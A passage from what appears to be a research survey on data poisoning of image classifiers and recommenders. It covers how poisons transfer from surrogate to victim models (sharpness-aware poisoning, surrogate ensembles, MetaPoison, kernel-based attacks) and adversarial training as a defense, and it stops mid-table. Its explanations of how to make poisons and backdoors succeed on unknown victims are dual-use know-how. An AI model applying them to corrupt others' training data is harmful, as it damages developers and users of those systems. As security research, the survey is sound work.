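They took this step from a training method. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, train networks to have a low training loss throughout a small neighborhood of their weights, and found 0.05 to be a good default radius. The exact worst point in the neighborhood is hard to find, so they treat the loss as linear and take one step of length $\rho$ uphill:

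$$\hat v = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)\rVert},$$

written here with the attacker's loss. The attacker then improves the poison at the shifted weights $\theta^*+\hat v$. If the underlying attack is gradient matching, the poisons have to match the target's gradient at those weights.

Under the same linear approximation, the worst loss in the neighborhood is $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)\rVert$. The attacker may therefore accept a somewhat higher loss on the surrogate to get a smaller gradient norm. The table compares two hypothetical poisons.

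| | Poison A | Poison B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's loss on the surrogate | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Length of its gradient | 20 | 2 |
| Worst loss within 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Probability of the attacker's label on the surrogate | 82% | 61% |
| Probability at the worst nearby weights | 30% | 55% |

An ordinary attacker would choose A, but a sharpness-aware attacker would choose B because, with B, the target keeps the attacker's label even at the worst nearby weights.

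The attacker's loss depends only on the target, the desired label and the weights, so neither poison changes its shape. A poison can only steer training to weights around which that loss is already flat.

### Which loss has to be flat

The method by Foret and colleagues flattens the training loss, which the victim can see and minimize. The attack by He and colleagues needs the attacker's loss to be flat. One loss can be flat where the other is steep. At the end of training, the gradient of the training loss is close to zero, but the attacker's loss may still have a steep slope at the same weights.

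The difference matters for detecting such poisons. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) tests, among other cases, a ResNet-18 with He and colleagues' backdoor and 1% of the training images poisoned. Test accuracy and ordinary measures of sharpness fail to distinguish faulty models from sound ones, but a measure of sharpness along particular directions succeeds. *Deferred Poisoning* (2024) describes an attack that manipulates the Hessian for another purpose, to produce a model that looks normal during training but is extremely vulnerable afterward.

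Flatness in this sense also differs from V, the variance that Demontis and colleagues measure by retraining the surrogate on fresh data. That retraining can move the weights any distance, whereas flatness here concerns weight changes of at most 0.05 on the same data.

### Results on image networks

He and colleagues built poisons on a ResNet-18 and tested them on newly trained victim models of three architectures. The last two columns give each success rate as a share of the same attack's rate on ResNet-18.

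| Victim | Gradient matching | Sharpness-aware version | Share kept, original | Share kept, sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.1% | 80.1% | – | – |
| VGG11 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 59% | 59% |
| Vision transformer | 36.2% | 41.5% | 50% | 52% |

The sharpness-aware attack succeeds more often than the original in every comparison, by 5 to 7 percentage points. Changing the architecture lowers the original attack's success rate by 30 points on VGG11 and 37 on the vision transformer, so the new method recovers only about 15% of the loss in each case. Both attacks also keep nearly the same share of their success when the architecture changes. This suggests that the method makes the poison stronger but doesn't make it transfer much better. If each rate came from only 100 trials, the standard error of each difference would be six or seven points, so even the gains would be uncertain.

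He and colleagues also report two very different success rates for Souri and colleagues' backdoor on VGG11s, 85.8% in one table and 31.9% in another, without explaining the difference. The tables probably use different surrogates, because the lower rate matches the backdoor's original result with a ResNet-18 surrogate and the higher one is close to the 86.6% that Souri and colleagues report in one test with a VGG11 surrogate. If so, the choice of surrogate accounts for 54 percentage points, about ten times the gain from the sharpness-aware objective.

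### Victims trained for flatness

The set of plausible victims includes only models that minimize the ordinary training loss, but many developers minimize something else. Mix-up, for example, trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. When Souri and colleagues trained ResNet-18 victims with mix-up, their backdoor's success rate fell from 85% to 70%, even though the architecture was the same. Accuracy on clean images fell by only about one point.

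A victim can also train with sharpness-aware minimization. In the two-weight example, the training loss curves least in the direction of $a$ when $b=0$, so this method gradually moves $b$ toward zero from any starting point. This makes retraining more predictable, but it helps the attacker only if the attacker's loss is low at $b=0$. The attack would succeed on every victim if that loss were $b^2$, but with $(b-3)^2$ it now fails on every victim, with a loss of 9.

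Flat training therefore doesn't favor either side in general. An attacker who expects the victim to use it would do better to train the surrogate the same way than to search more carefully around an ordinary surrogate, since a search within 0.05 of $b=3$ never comes near $b=0$.

### Why a search near one network might help on another

The neighborhood is tiny compared with the distance between two networks of the same architecture. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a step of length 0.05, spread evenly, changes each weight by roughly 0.000015. If a second ResNet-18 differed from the first by 0.01 in every weight, it would be 33 units away, more than 600 times the radius. The search can't reach a VGG11 at any radius, because a VGG11 doesn't correspond to any point in the ResNet-18's weight space.

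The gains on other architectures therefore can't come from including those architectures in the search. They may reflect a stronger attack, as the nearly constant shares in the table suggest. The shifted weights may also keep the poison from overfitting to the surrogate's exact weights. Averaging over several surrogates is another way to prevent this overfitting.

Shifting the surrogate's weights by the same distance in a random direction, instead of the worst one, could help separate these possibilities from He and colleagues' explanation. If the resulting poisons transferred equally well, preparing for the worst nearby model would not explain the improvement. It would also help to measure the slope of the attacker's loss in the trained victims. If their explanation is right, the slope should be smaller where the sharpness-aware poison succeeds and the original fails.

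### Recommender systems

The same idea seems to improve transfer more in recommender systems. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) study attackers who register fake users to promote chosen items. The fake users watch or buy selected items, and the system then trains on their histories along with everyone else's. Xie and colleagues added the sharpness-aware step to several existing attacks, including RevAdv.

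On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the attacker added one fake user for every hundred real ones and promoted five random films. The surrogate was WRMF, which represents each user and film by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts a user's interest in a film from the product of their embeddings. One victim, BPR, learns to rank pairs of items, and the other three victims also use the network of links between users and items. The table shows the hit rate, which measures how often the promoted films appear in users' top 20 recommendations.

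| Victim | No attack | RevAdv | Sharpness-aware RevAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (the surrogate's type) | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
| BPR | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.96% | 2.29% |
| SimGCL | 1.52% | 2.03% | 2.34% |

The original attack raised the hit rate by 1.29 percentage points on WRMF and 0.39 on BPR. The sharpness-aware version raised it by 1.69 and 1.40 points. The effect on BPR rose from 30% to 83% of the effect on WRMF, whereas the corresponding shares for image networks hardly changed. BPR and LightGCN also gained more than WRMF on two other datasets, one of check-ins and one of books. A typical run of the sharpness-aware version took 483 seconds instead of 465.

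Xie and colleagues support the method with a bound on the victim's loss. Suppose the victim's weights $\theta^v$ lie within $\epsilon$ of the surrogate's, and the gradient of the attacker's loss changes at a rate of at most $M$. Then

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^v) \le L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*) + \epsilon\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)\rVert + \tfrac12 M\epsilon^2 .$$

The sharpness-aware attacker minimizes the first two terms. The algebra is correct, but the bound assumes that the victim ends up close to the surrogate, which is most of what an explanation of transfer would have to show. Xie and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because all these systems learn user and item embeddings from the same data.

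But even two copies of WRMF can violate the assumption. If one copy represents both a user and a film by (1, 0) and the other represents both by (0, 1), both copies predict an interest of 1. Yet the two sets of embeddings are 2 units apart, 40 times the radius of 0.05 that Xie and colleagues use. More generally, rotating all the embeddings together leaves every prediction unchanged. Since the attacker's loss depends only on predictions, an attack can transfer perfectly between models whose weights are far apart. Distance between weights is therefore a poor measure of how different two recommenders are, and the bound doesn't cover most cases in which the attack transfers.

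Their experiments with the radius also don't fit the idea of covering more victims. The attack improved as the radius grew to a moderate size, then weakened as it grew further. They suggest that a larger step leads to weights that no properly trained recommender would have. If so, the search leaves the set of plausible victims well before it reaches the other models.

Some of the evidence also needs checking. Xie and colleagues repeated the MovieLens experiment with LightGCN as the surrogate and reported exactly the same hit rates for the sharpness-aware attack as in the first experiment, 7.83% on WRMF and 4.34% on BPR. Two different surrogates could produce identical results by chance, but a copying error seems more likely. If the figures belong to the second experiment, the improvement on BPR in the first is unknown.

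### How unlearnable data shape the training loss

Availability poisons can change the flatness of the training loss. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) measured sharpness as the largest change in training loss when they moved the weights of one layer at a time by up to 0.05 and kept the other layers fixed. For most kinds of unlearnable CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18s trained on them had lower sharpness than clean-trained networks, and their sharpness fell further during training.

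On this view, flatness makes the data unlearnable. If moving the weights barely changes the loss, each training step achieves little and the network stops learning. But the flatness could equally be a result of the shortcut, since a network that already fits its training images very confidently has little loss left to reduce.

Adversarial poisons can harm a model without flattening its training loss. Ye and colleagues counted the parts of each poisoned network whose sharpness exceeded a threshold, and divided by the count for a clean-trained network. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, error-minimizing noise and adversarial poisons both reduced a ResNet-18 to 1.2% accuracy, but the ratio was 0.011 for error-minimizing noise and 2.27 for adversarial poisons. They conclude that adversarial poisons are not truly unlearnable, because the network keeps learning the wrong features.

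The effect on sharpness also depends on the architecture. The table gives the ratios for CIFAR-10, recalculated from Ye and colleagues' counts because some of their published ratios divide by the count for a clean ResNet-18 instead of a clean network of the same type. The one-pixel shortcut marks each class by changing a single pixel.

| Victim | Error-minimizing noise | One-pixel shortcut | Adversarial poisons |
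|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 1.64 |
| SENet-18 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 1.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.36 | 1.64 | 6.04 |
| Vision transformer | 1.57 | 2.36 | 1.69 |

All three poisons made the vision transformer's loss landscape sharper by this measure. Yet error-minimizing noise reduced a vision transformer's accuracy to 24% in Cai and colleagues' tests, so the noise can transfer to an architecture without the flattening seen in a ResNet-18.

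## How closely the surrogate must resemble the victim

How similar a surrogate must be to its victim depends on why poisons transfer. A poison should weaken as the two networks become less alike if transfer depends on aligned gradients or shared features, but not if the poison is only a shortcut.

For availability poisons that cover a whole dataset, the shortcut prediction mostly holds, since noise made using a linear classifier, or no surrogate at all, can ruin deep networks. Targeted poisons depend much more on the surrogate. An attacker who doesn't know the victim can try to compensate by making the poison work on average across different architectures, stages of training, or random changes to the images. If averaging over one of these makes a poison transfer better, the original poison probably depended on something specific to its surrogate or the surrogate's training.

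### Averaging over architectures

An attacker can build a poison on an ensemble of surrogates by minimizing the attack's average loss over all of them. In gradient matching, the cosine similarity between the poison and target gradients is computed separately for each surrogate, so the surrogates can have different architectures.

Geiping and colleagues compared three sets of surrogates on Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark:

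| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two each of ResNet-18, MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Three extra ResNet-18 surrogates did not improve the attack on VGG11. The mixed ensemble raised the attack's success rate by 28 percentage points, about five times the standard error of the difference. The mixed ensemble also had two more surrogates, but the second row suggests that adding surrogates doesn't help by itself, so the gain probably came from including VGG11s.

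A simple model shows why this could happen. Each network has a direction in which changing the poisoned pixels most helps the attacker. In the model, this direction is the sum of three perpendicular parts: one of length 1 that all networks share, one of length 2 that only networks of the same architecture share, and one of length 4 that depends on the random seed. Averaging over four ResNets halves the part due to the seed but leaves the part specific to ResNets unchanged. The table gives the cosine between the ensemble's average direction and that of a new victim.

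| Surrogates | New ResNet | New VGG | Architecture not in any ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Four ResNets | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Two each of ResNet, MobileNet and VGG | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

In this model, adding ResNets to the surrogate ensemble mainly strengthens the attack on ResNet victims. Adding VGGs strengthens the attack on VGG victims but somewhat weakens it on ResNets. The attack improves only a little on victims whose architecture is not in the ensemble.

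Adding two MobileNet-V2s to the ensemble, however, hardly changed the success rate on that architecture. Geiping and colleagues suggest this may be because ResNet-18 already resembles MobileNet-V2. But Chen and colleagues' car poisons worked twice as often on MobileNet-V2s when the surrogate was a MobileNet-V2 instead of a ResNet-18, though that attack used a different objective and a perturbation bound of 16. Another possible reason is that a single perturbation within the benchmark's bound of 8 may be too small to work on three architectures at once.

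Geiping and colleagues conclude that the mixed ensemble lets the poison generalize across architectures. However, the ensemble contained every architecture they tested, so the attacker had to know or guess the victim's architecture. A stricter test would be to leave VGG11 out of the ensemble and check whether a mixture of other networks still helps. Zhu and colleagues' convex polytope results are mixed for the two architectures outside their ensemble. GoogLeNet was the hardest victim when all layers were retrained, while ResNet18 was the easiest with frozen extractors.

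### Averaging over stages of training

MetaPoison averages over networks with the same architecture but different weights. For each surrogate, the attacker simulates two training steps on a mixture of clean and poisoned images, then changes the poisons to lower the attacker's loss at the resulting weights:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(X_p;\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(X_p;\theta_1), \qquad X_p \leftarrow X_p - \beta\,\nabla_{X_p} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2).$$

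Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ is the size of the change to the poisons. The clean images are also part of $L_{\text{train}}$, but the attacker can't change them.

With only one simulated step, this would nearly be gradient matching. If the step is small,

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) \approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_0) - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_0)^\top \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(X_p;\theta_0),$$

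so the attacker lowers the loss by making the two parameter gradients point the same way. The difference is that longer gradients also help here, whereas gradient matching considers only their direction. A second step also takes into account how the first one changes the gradients. Huang and colleagues found that one step produced inferior poisons, while any number from two to nine worked about equally well.

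The 24 surrogates are at different points in training, from the first pass through the data to the 24th. After each change to the poisons, every surrogate trains for another pass on clean data. The attacker averages the loss over all 24 surrogates, so the poisons have to push the weights in a direction that helps the attack at whatever stage of training the victim model processes them.

This averaging was essential, because poisons built on one surrogate were ineffective. Success rose with the size of the ensemble until it leveled off at around 24 surrogates. Restarting the surrogates from new random weights mattered less, raising the success rate from 51% to 60%. If each figure comes from 100 victims, that nine-point difference is not much larger than its standard error of seven points.

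The attacker's loss on the surrogates was a poor guide to success on victims. In one test with a 10% budget, the average loss after two simulated training steps fell from about 9 to 4 over the first 25 changes to the poisons, then stopped improving. The surrogates would have mislabeled the target only if the loss had fallen below zero. Yet the poisons' success on new victims kept rising for up to 200 changes. Two training steps on the poisons only nudge a network toward the wrong label, but these small effects add up over a whole training run. A surrogate therefore doesn't have to reproduce the victim's final weights, as long as the poisons push both networks in a direction that helps the attacker most of the time.

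The attacker also doesn't need to know which poisons the victim will collect. Huang and colleagues built 5,000 poisons together and gave victims only 500 of them. These worked slightly better than 500 poisons built from the same images without the other 4,500, so the poisons don't seem to depend much on one another.

MetaPoison's ensemble contains only one architecture, but poisons built on ResNet20s still succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other two architectures tested, one of which was a VGG13. This seems to contradict Geiping and colleagues' finding that four ResNet-18s were no better than one against VGG11. The reason may be that averaging over the whole course of training removes more of the surrogate's quirks than averaging over several fully trained networks.

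But Huang and colleagues' victims were also easier to attack. The victims were trained without augmentation or weight decay, and the attacker could shift the images' colors slightly as well as change each pixel by up to 8. When Geiping and colleagues ran MetaPoison against ResNet-18s with a more realistic training recipe, it succeeded 42.5% of the time, compared with 90% for gradient matching. The success rate was also lower in Huang and colleagues' own test on Google's Cloud AutoML, where poisons built on ResNet20s succeeded somewhat more than 15% of the time with a budget of 0.5%.

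Poisons can transfer without coinciding with the target in either model's feature space, though the surrogate and victim may still need to learn similar features. When Huang and colleagues plotted the last-layer features of a victim trained from scratch, the target moved steadily from its own class toward the poisons' class during training. In a fine-tuned victim, the poisons' features didn't overlap with the target's even before fine-tuning began.

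### Averaging over random changes to the images

A poison built on unaltered images may depend on exact pixel positions, so data augmentation during the victim's training can defeat it even if the victim has the same architecture as the surrogate.

Geiping and colleagues address this with differentiable augmentation. At each optimization step, they randomly shift and crop each poison and sometimes flip it, then interpolate between pixels to restore its original size. They compute the gradient through this process to find how to change the original pixels so that the transformed image still pushes the weights in the direction the attacker wants. Over many steps, this favors perturbations that work under most transformations.

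The experiments tested the method on ResNet-18s, with a 1% poisoning budget and a perturbation bound of 16. The table follows the published version, including its entries showing which victim models used data augmentation.

| Number of surrogates | Attacker uses augmentation | Victim uses augmentation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | 100% |
| 1 | No | Yes | 32.5% |
| 8 | No | No | 78.75% |
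| 1 | Yes | Yes | 91.25% |

The second and fourth rows give the clearest comparison. When the victim trained with augmentation, a poison built without it succeeded about a third of the time, while one built with it succeeded nine times out of ten. Both poisons used the same surrogate architecture and the same number of surrogates. The poison built without augmentation usually failed because the victim's image processing disrupted it, not because the two networks were too different.

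Geiping and colleagues say that differentiable augmentation can replace an ensemble of eight models, but their table marks the victims in the third row as not using augmentation. If that label is correct, eight surrogates did worse than one against the same kind of victim. A misprint seems more likely. If those victims did use augmentation, the ensemble raised the success rate from 32.5% to 78.75%, which would fit the claim. Averaging over surrogates would then partly protect a poison against random crops, perhaps by removing fine details that only one network responds to. The data still wouldn't show which method is better, since the last two success rates have standard errors of about 12 and 6 points.

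The first row shows that a single surrogate can be enough when the victim differs only in its random seed. MetaPoison needed an ensemble of surrogates even in that case. The two experiments used different networks and perturbation bounds, but the contrast suggests that the effect of not knowing the victim's weights depends on the attack as well as the networks.

In these results, augmentation during the victim's training reduced the attack's effect by 67.5 points, far more than the difference between ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 in the benchmark. If an experiment changes the architecture and the training recipe together, researchers could easily mistake a fragile perturbation for a mismatch between models.

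### Very wide networks as kernel methods

An ensemble can include only a limited number of networks. But neural tangent kernel theory makes it possible to average over all of an architecture's possible random starting weights at once, provided that each layer has a huge number of neurons.

Consider a network with a single output $f(x;\theta)$, trained with a squared loss. A training step on an image $x$ with the label $y$ moves the weights, which also changes the output for any other image $x'$. To first order, with learning rate $\eta$, that output changes by

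$$-\eta\,\big(f(x)-y\big)\,K(x,x'), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)^\top\,\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta).$$

The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how strongly training on one image $x$ affects the network's output for another image $x'$. If the output for $x$ is 0.5 too low, the learning rate is 0.1, and the kernel is 2, one training step on $x$ raises the output for $x'$ by 0.1.

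In an ordinary network, the kernel changes during training because the gradients depend on the weights. But the wider the network, the less each weight has to move to fit the data, and the less the kernel changes. As *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) summarizes, an infinitely wide network trained with tiny steps is equivalent to a kernel machine, which makes predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between examples. That measure, the kernel, depends on the architecture but not on the data, and it stays constant throughout training.

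A fixed kernel makes it possible to calculate the effect of training without training anything. Let $K$ be the table of kernel values between all pairs of training images, $k(x)$ the list of values between a new image and each training image, and $y$ the list of training labels. After training for a time $t$, the average output of such networks over all random starts is

$$\bar f_t(x) = k(x)^\top K^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta K t}\big)\,y .$$

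As $t$ grows, the exponential term shrinks to zero and the network fits its training labels exactly.

For example, suppose the training set consists of one dog, labeled +1, and one cat, labeled −1. Each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0 with the other. A new dog picture has a kernel value of 0.6 with the training dog and 0.2 with the training cat, so its output after full training is $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$, and the network correctly calls it a dog. If an attacker alters the training images so that these values become 0.3 and 0.5, the output becomes −0.2, and the network calls the new picture a cat. If training stops at $\eta t = 1$, both outputs are 63% as large, but their signs are the same.

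The kernel is closely related to gradient alignment. With a squared loss, the dot product of the poison's and target's parameter gradients is their kernel value multiplied by the network's errors on the two images. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) similarly describes the kernel as the cosine between two examples' gradients without dividing by their lengths. It uses the kernel to estimate how much poisoning an example changes the training update when developers fine-tune a model by training small added matrices. Granziol also uses kernels to model wide networks, but to study backdoors.

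Much of what gradient matching has to assume would therefore hold for infinitely wide networks. The kernel value between a poison and the target would stay fixed during training, although the errors that multiply it would still change. The kernel value would also be the same for every random seed, so a poison should transfer between two networks of the same architecture, apart from the effect of their different initial outputs. Transfer between architectures would still depend on how similar their kernels are.

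### Poisoning with a kernel

*Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Yuan and Wu, 2021) uses the formula to build availability poisons. The attacker sets aside some clean images for validation and changes the rest to maximize the loss of $\bar f_t$ on the validation images. Each change to a training image alters the kernel values, and the formula turns these directly into new predictions. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient for each poisoned pixel without simulating training, whereas MetaPoison has to simulate a few training steps, which may not be representative.

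The calculation still requires a lot of computing resources because it inverts a matrix with one row and one column for each training image. Yuan and Wu divided CIFAR-10 into blocks of 4,000 images and poisoned each block separately, which took about five hours. Larger blocks made the attack much stronger. ResNet-18 victims kept 89.8% accuracy when the attacker optimized each image alone, but 49.6% with blocks of 1,000 and 39.7% with blocks of 4,000. Optimizing many images together may have helped because a shortcut requires images of the same class to share a pattern.

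Yuan and Wu used one kernel for five-layer fully connected networks and another for networks with two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The victims were ordinary finite-width networks, and the ResNet-18s and DenseNet-121s used augmentation and a different loss function from the one the theory assumes. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images with a bound of 8 and one training time $t$ for each kernel, as reported on their project page.

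| Victim | No poison | Fully connected kernel | Convolutional kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 49.6% | 20.6% | 28.8% |
| Fully connected network with another activation function | 54.6% | 26.0% | 32.1% |
| Small convolutional network | 78.1% | 36.1% | 40.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.9% | 39.7% | 33.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.7% | 47.4% | 37.8% |

Yuan and Wu conclude that each kernel generally works best on victims of its own type. The results support this for four of the five victims. The exception is the small convolutional network, whose accuracy fell further with the fully connected kernel, even though its layers match the convolutional kernel's. The matching kernel's advantage is also small compared with the damage either kernel does. The fully connected kernel lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18s, which are convolutional, by 52 points.

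However, the two kernels may be more alike than their names suggest. Yuan and Wu note in their supplementary material that both produce similar-looking perturbations. They suggest that very wide convolutional networks behave much like fully connected ones unless they include a pooling step that averages over the whole image. Their convolutional kernel omits this step to save computation, so the comparison is a weak test of whether architecture matters.

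The choice of training time sometimes mattered more than the choice of kernel. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18s for different values of $t$:

| Kernel | t = 1 | t = 8 | t = 64 | t = 512 | t = 4,096 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 39.7% | 37.9% | 36.5% | 39.4% | 39.7% | 89.9% |
| Convolutional | 34.7% | 33.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% | 52.5% | 81.5% |

A poison designed for a kernel method trained to completion did almost no harm with the fully connected kernel. Yuan and Wu observe that small values of the training time $t$ produce smooth, simple patterns and large values produce finer ones, which agrees with earlier findings that networks learn smooth patterns first. They also tested poisons from the fully connected kernel on 1,200 other kernels with different depths and initial weights. Poisons designed for short training worked better on kernels that had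 trained briefly, while those designed for long training worked better on kernels that had trained longer. The surrogate and victim therefore need to learn the poison's pattern at a similar stage of training, even if their architectures differ.

### Why a fixed kernel can poison real networks

A fixed kernel leaves out feature learning, in which a network develops new ways of representing its inputs. An ordinary network's measure of similarity adapts to the data, so training can lead it to treat two dogs in different poses as more alike. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, conclude that the kernel gives only a rough first-order approximation for networks used in practice. Loo, Hasani and colleagues, in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, study how the kernels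 of real networks change during training, which can't happen at infinite width.

Yuan and Wu give several reasons why their poisons still work on real networks. One is that the formula describes the average of infinitely many networks with different starting weights, so the poison can't overfit to any one of them. This is a good argument for transfer between random seeds but not between architectures, because every network in the average has the same architecture. They also argue that infinitely wide networks can approximate any function and so cover victims of any architecture. But two architectures that can both represent every function may still learn very different things from the same poisoned dataset.

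Their third reason is that a wider surrogate's loss varies more smoothly with the poisoned data, which helps the attacker avoid poor local optima. As they widened their networks, the curvature of this loss became more evenly spread across directions. Attacks with one large step were also often nearly as strong as those with ten small steps, as expected if the loss is smooth. The argument resembles Demontis and colleagues' explanation of why strongly regularized surrogates sometimes produce better poisons than the victim itself. It explains why the attacker finds a strong poison on the surrogate, but not why a very different victim responds to it.

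The shortcut view can explain that response. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) fitted a linear classifier to CIFAR-10 images carrying Yuan and Wu's perturbations. It classified 99.8% of them correctly, compared with 48.0% of clean images. They also cite an experiment by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues in which subtracting the linear patterns from the poisoned images raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 40.8% to 82.2%. Most of the harm therefore came from patterns simple enough for a linear classifier to use. A kernel can find such patterns without modeling feature learning, and a real network can learn them before its features have developed much.

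If so, the infinite average doesn't explain why these poisons transfer. Hapuarachchi and Xiong started with pretrained ResNet-50s and trained them on several kinds of poisoned data. Accuracy on clean images was 55.3% with the kernel's perturbations, 47.3% with Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise, which requires no surrogate, and 30.8% with error-minimizing noise. Pretraining weakens many availability poisons, so these results are weak evidence about victims trained from scratch. But the original experiments found a similar ranking for new ResNet-18s and DenseNet-121s, and error-minimizing noise from a single ResNet-18 left both with about 20% accuracy.

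Yuan and Wu's results provide little evidence about how closely a surrogate must resemble the victim of a targeted attack, because shortcuts explain such attacks poorly. The kernel could still help answer that question, because its values for pairs of images can be compared between any two networks, even if their parameter gradients can't be compared directly. Researchers could measure the kernel values between the poisons and the target in each network during training, then check whether poisons transfer best where the values agree.

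## What adversarially robust surrogates and victims change

If poisons transfer through fragile patterns that models share, a victim that ignores such patterns should be immune. Adversarial training, the standard defense against evasion, aims to produce such models. At each training step, the developer alters the images to raise the model's loss as much as possible, then trains on the altered images:

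$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\lVert a_i\rVert_\infty\le r}\; \ell(x_i+a_i,\, y_i;\,\theta).$$

The training radius $r$ is the largest change the developer makes to any pixel during training, measured on the same scale as the attacker's perturbation bound. If a change of that size can erase or reverse a pattern, the model can no longer keep its loss low by relying on that pattern and has to learn something else.

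Most availability poisons fail against adversarially trained victims. But adversarial training also defeats poisons that contain no natural features, so the failures don't confirm the non-robust-feature view. Experiments that vary the surrogate's robustness are more informative.

### A bound on the harm from small perturbations

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, show why adversarial training should limit the harm from any small perturbation. Suppose an attacker turns an image $x$ into $x'$ by changing each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. If the training radius is at least $\epsilon$, the region that the developer searches around $x'$ includes the clean image $x$. The worst loss in that region is therefore at least as high as the loss on $x$:

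$$\ell(x,y;\theta)\;\le\;\max_{\lVert a\rVert_\infty\le r}\ell(x'+a,\,y;\,\theta) \qquad\text{if } r\ge\epsilon .$$

The model's average loss on clean images can't exceed its average adversarial loss on the poisoned ones. The developer can lower this limit with adversarial training, without knowing how the attacker made the poison.

The bound can still allow many errors. In *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images. It classified 85% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 52% of images altered to fool it. If a model also classified 52% of poisoned images correctly under attack, the bound would guarantee only 52% accuracy on clean images.

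In practice, victims do much better than that. Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on several kinds of poisoned CIFAR-10 data, with a perturbation bound and a training radius of 8. They also trained some with random noise of the same size. The table shows accuracy on clean images.

| Poison | Ordinary training | Random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
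| Each image altered toward another class | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
| Each image altered toward its own class | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
| One adversarial pattern per class | 9.4% | 10.5% | 86.4% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |

Random noise hardly helped against most of the poisons, so adversarial training's search for the worst change matters. But even without any poison, adversarial training lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by nine percentage points. On ImageNet, according to *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, it reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to 48%.

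Adversarial training also works when the radius is too small for the bound to apply. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) kept the perturbation bound at 8 and varied the training radius of ResNet-18 victims. The kernel-based noise comes from Yuan and Wu's attack.

| Training radius | No poison | Error-minimizing noise | Class-targeted adversarial poison | Kernel-based noise |
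|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.7% | 13.2% | 22.5% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 93.7% | 22.1% | 92.2% | 41.5% |
| 2 | 92.4% | 71.4% | 90.5% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 89.5% | 88.6% | 88.0% | 89.0% |

At a radius of 4, half the perturbation bound, all three poisons had almost no effect. The developer's search can't reach the clean images at that radius, so Tao and colleagues' theorem can't explain this result. Perhaps the developer only has to weaken the poison's pattern until the content of the images is easier to learn than the pattern.

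### Why the defense fits both views

In these experiments, natural fragile patterns were not consistently easier to suppress than artificial shortcuts. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 1 removed nearly all the harm from adversarial poisons but little of the harm from error-minimizing noise. On CIFAR-100 and a subset of ImageNet, the same radius removed nearly all the harm from both. Tao and colleagues found the reverse order in another experiment, in which they limited the straight-line size of each perturbation to 0.5. A training radius of about 0.1 countered most of the effect of random class patterns, while the best radius against adversarial poisons was about 0.25.

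The success of adversarial training as a defense doesn't show which of the two views is right. Random class patterns require no surrogate and contain no features of real objects, so they can work only as shortcuts. Images altered toward another class probably contain real features of that class. Victims adversarially trained on either kind of poison reached about 84% accuracy. An artificial shortcut also counts as a non-robust feature within the poisoned dataset, because it predicts the label there and a tiny change can reverse it.

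Tao and colleagues analyze a simple model that includes both cases. Suppose each image has one clear feature, which averages 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and 10,000 faint features, which average 0.01 for dogs and −0.01 for cats. All the features have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.02 may reverse the faint features, so that they average −0.01 for dogs, or strengthen them to 0.03. The best linear classifiers for each dataset would then have these accuracies on clean images:

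| Training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, radius 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92% | 84% |
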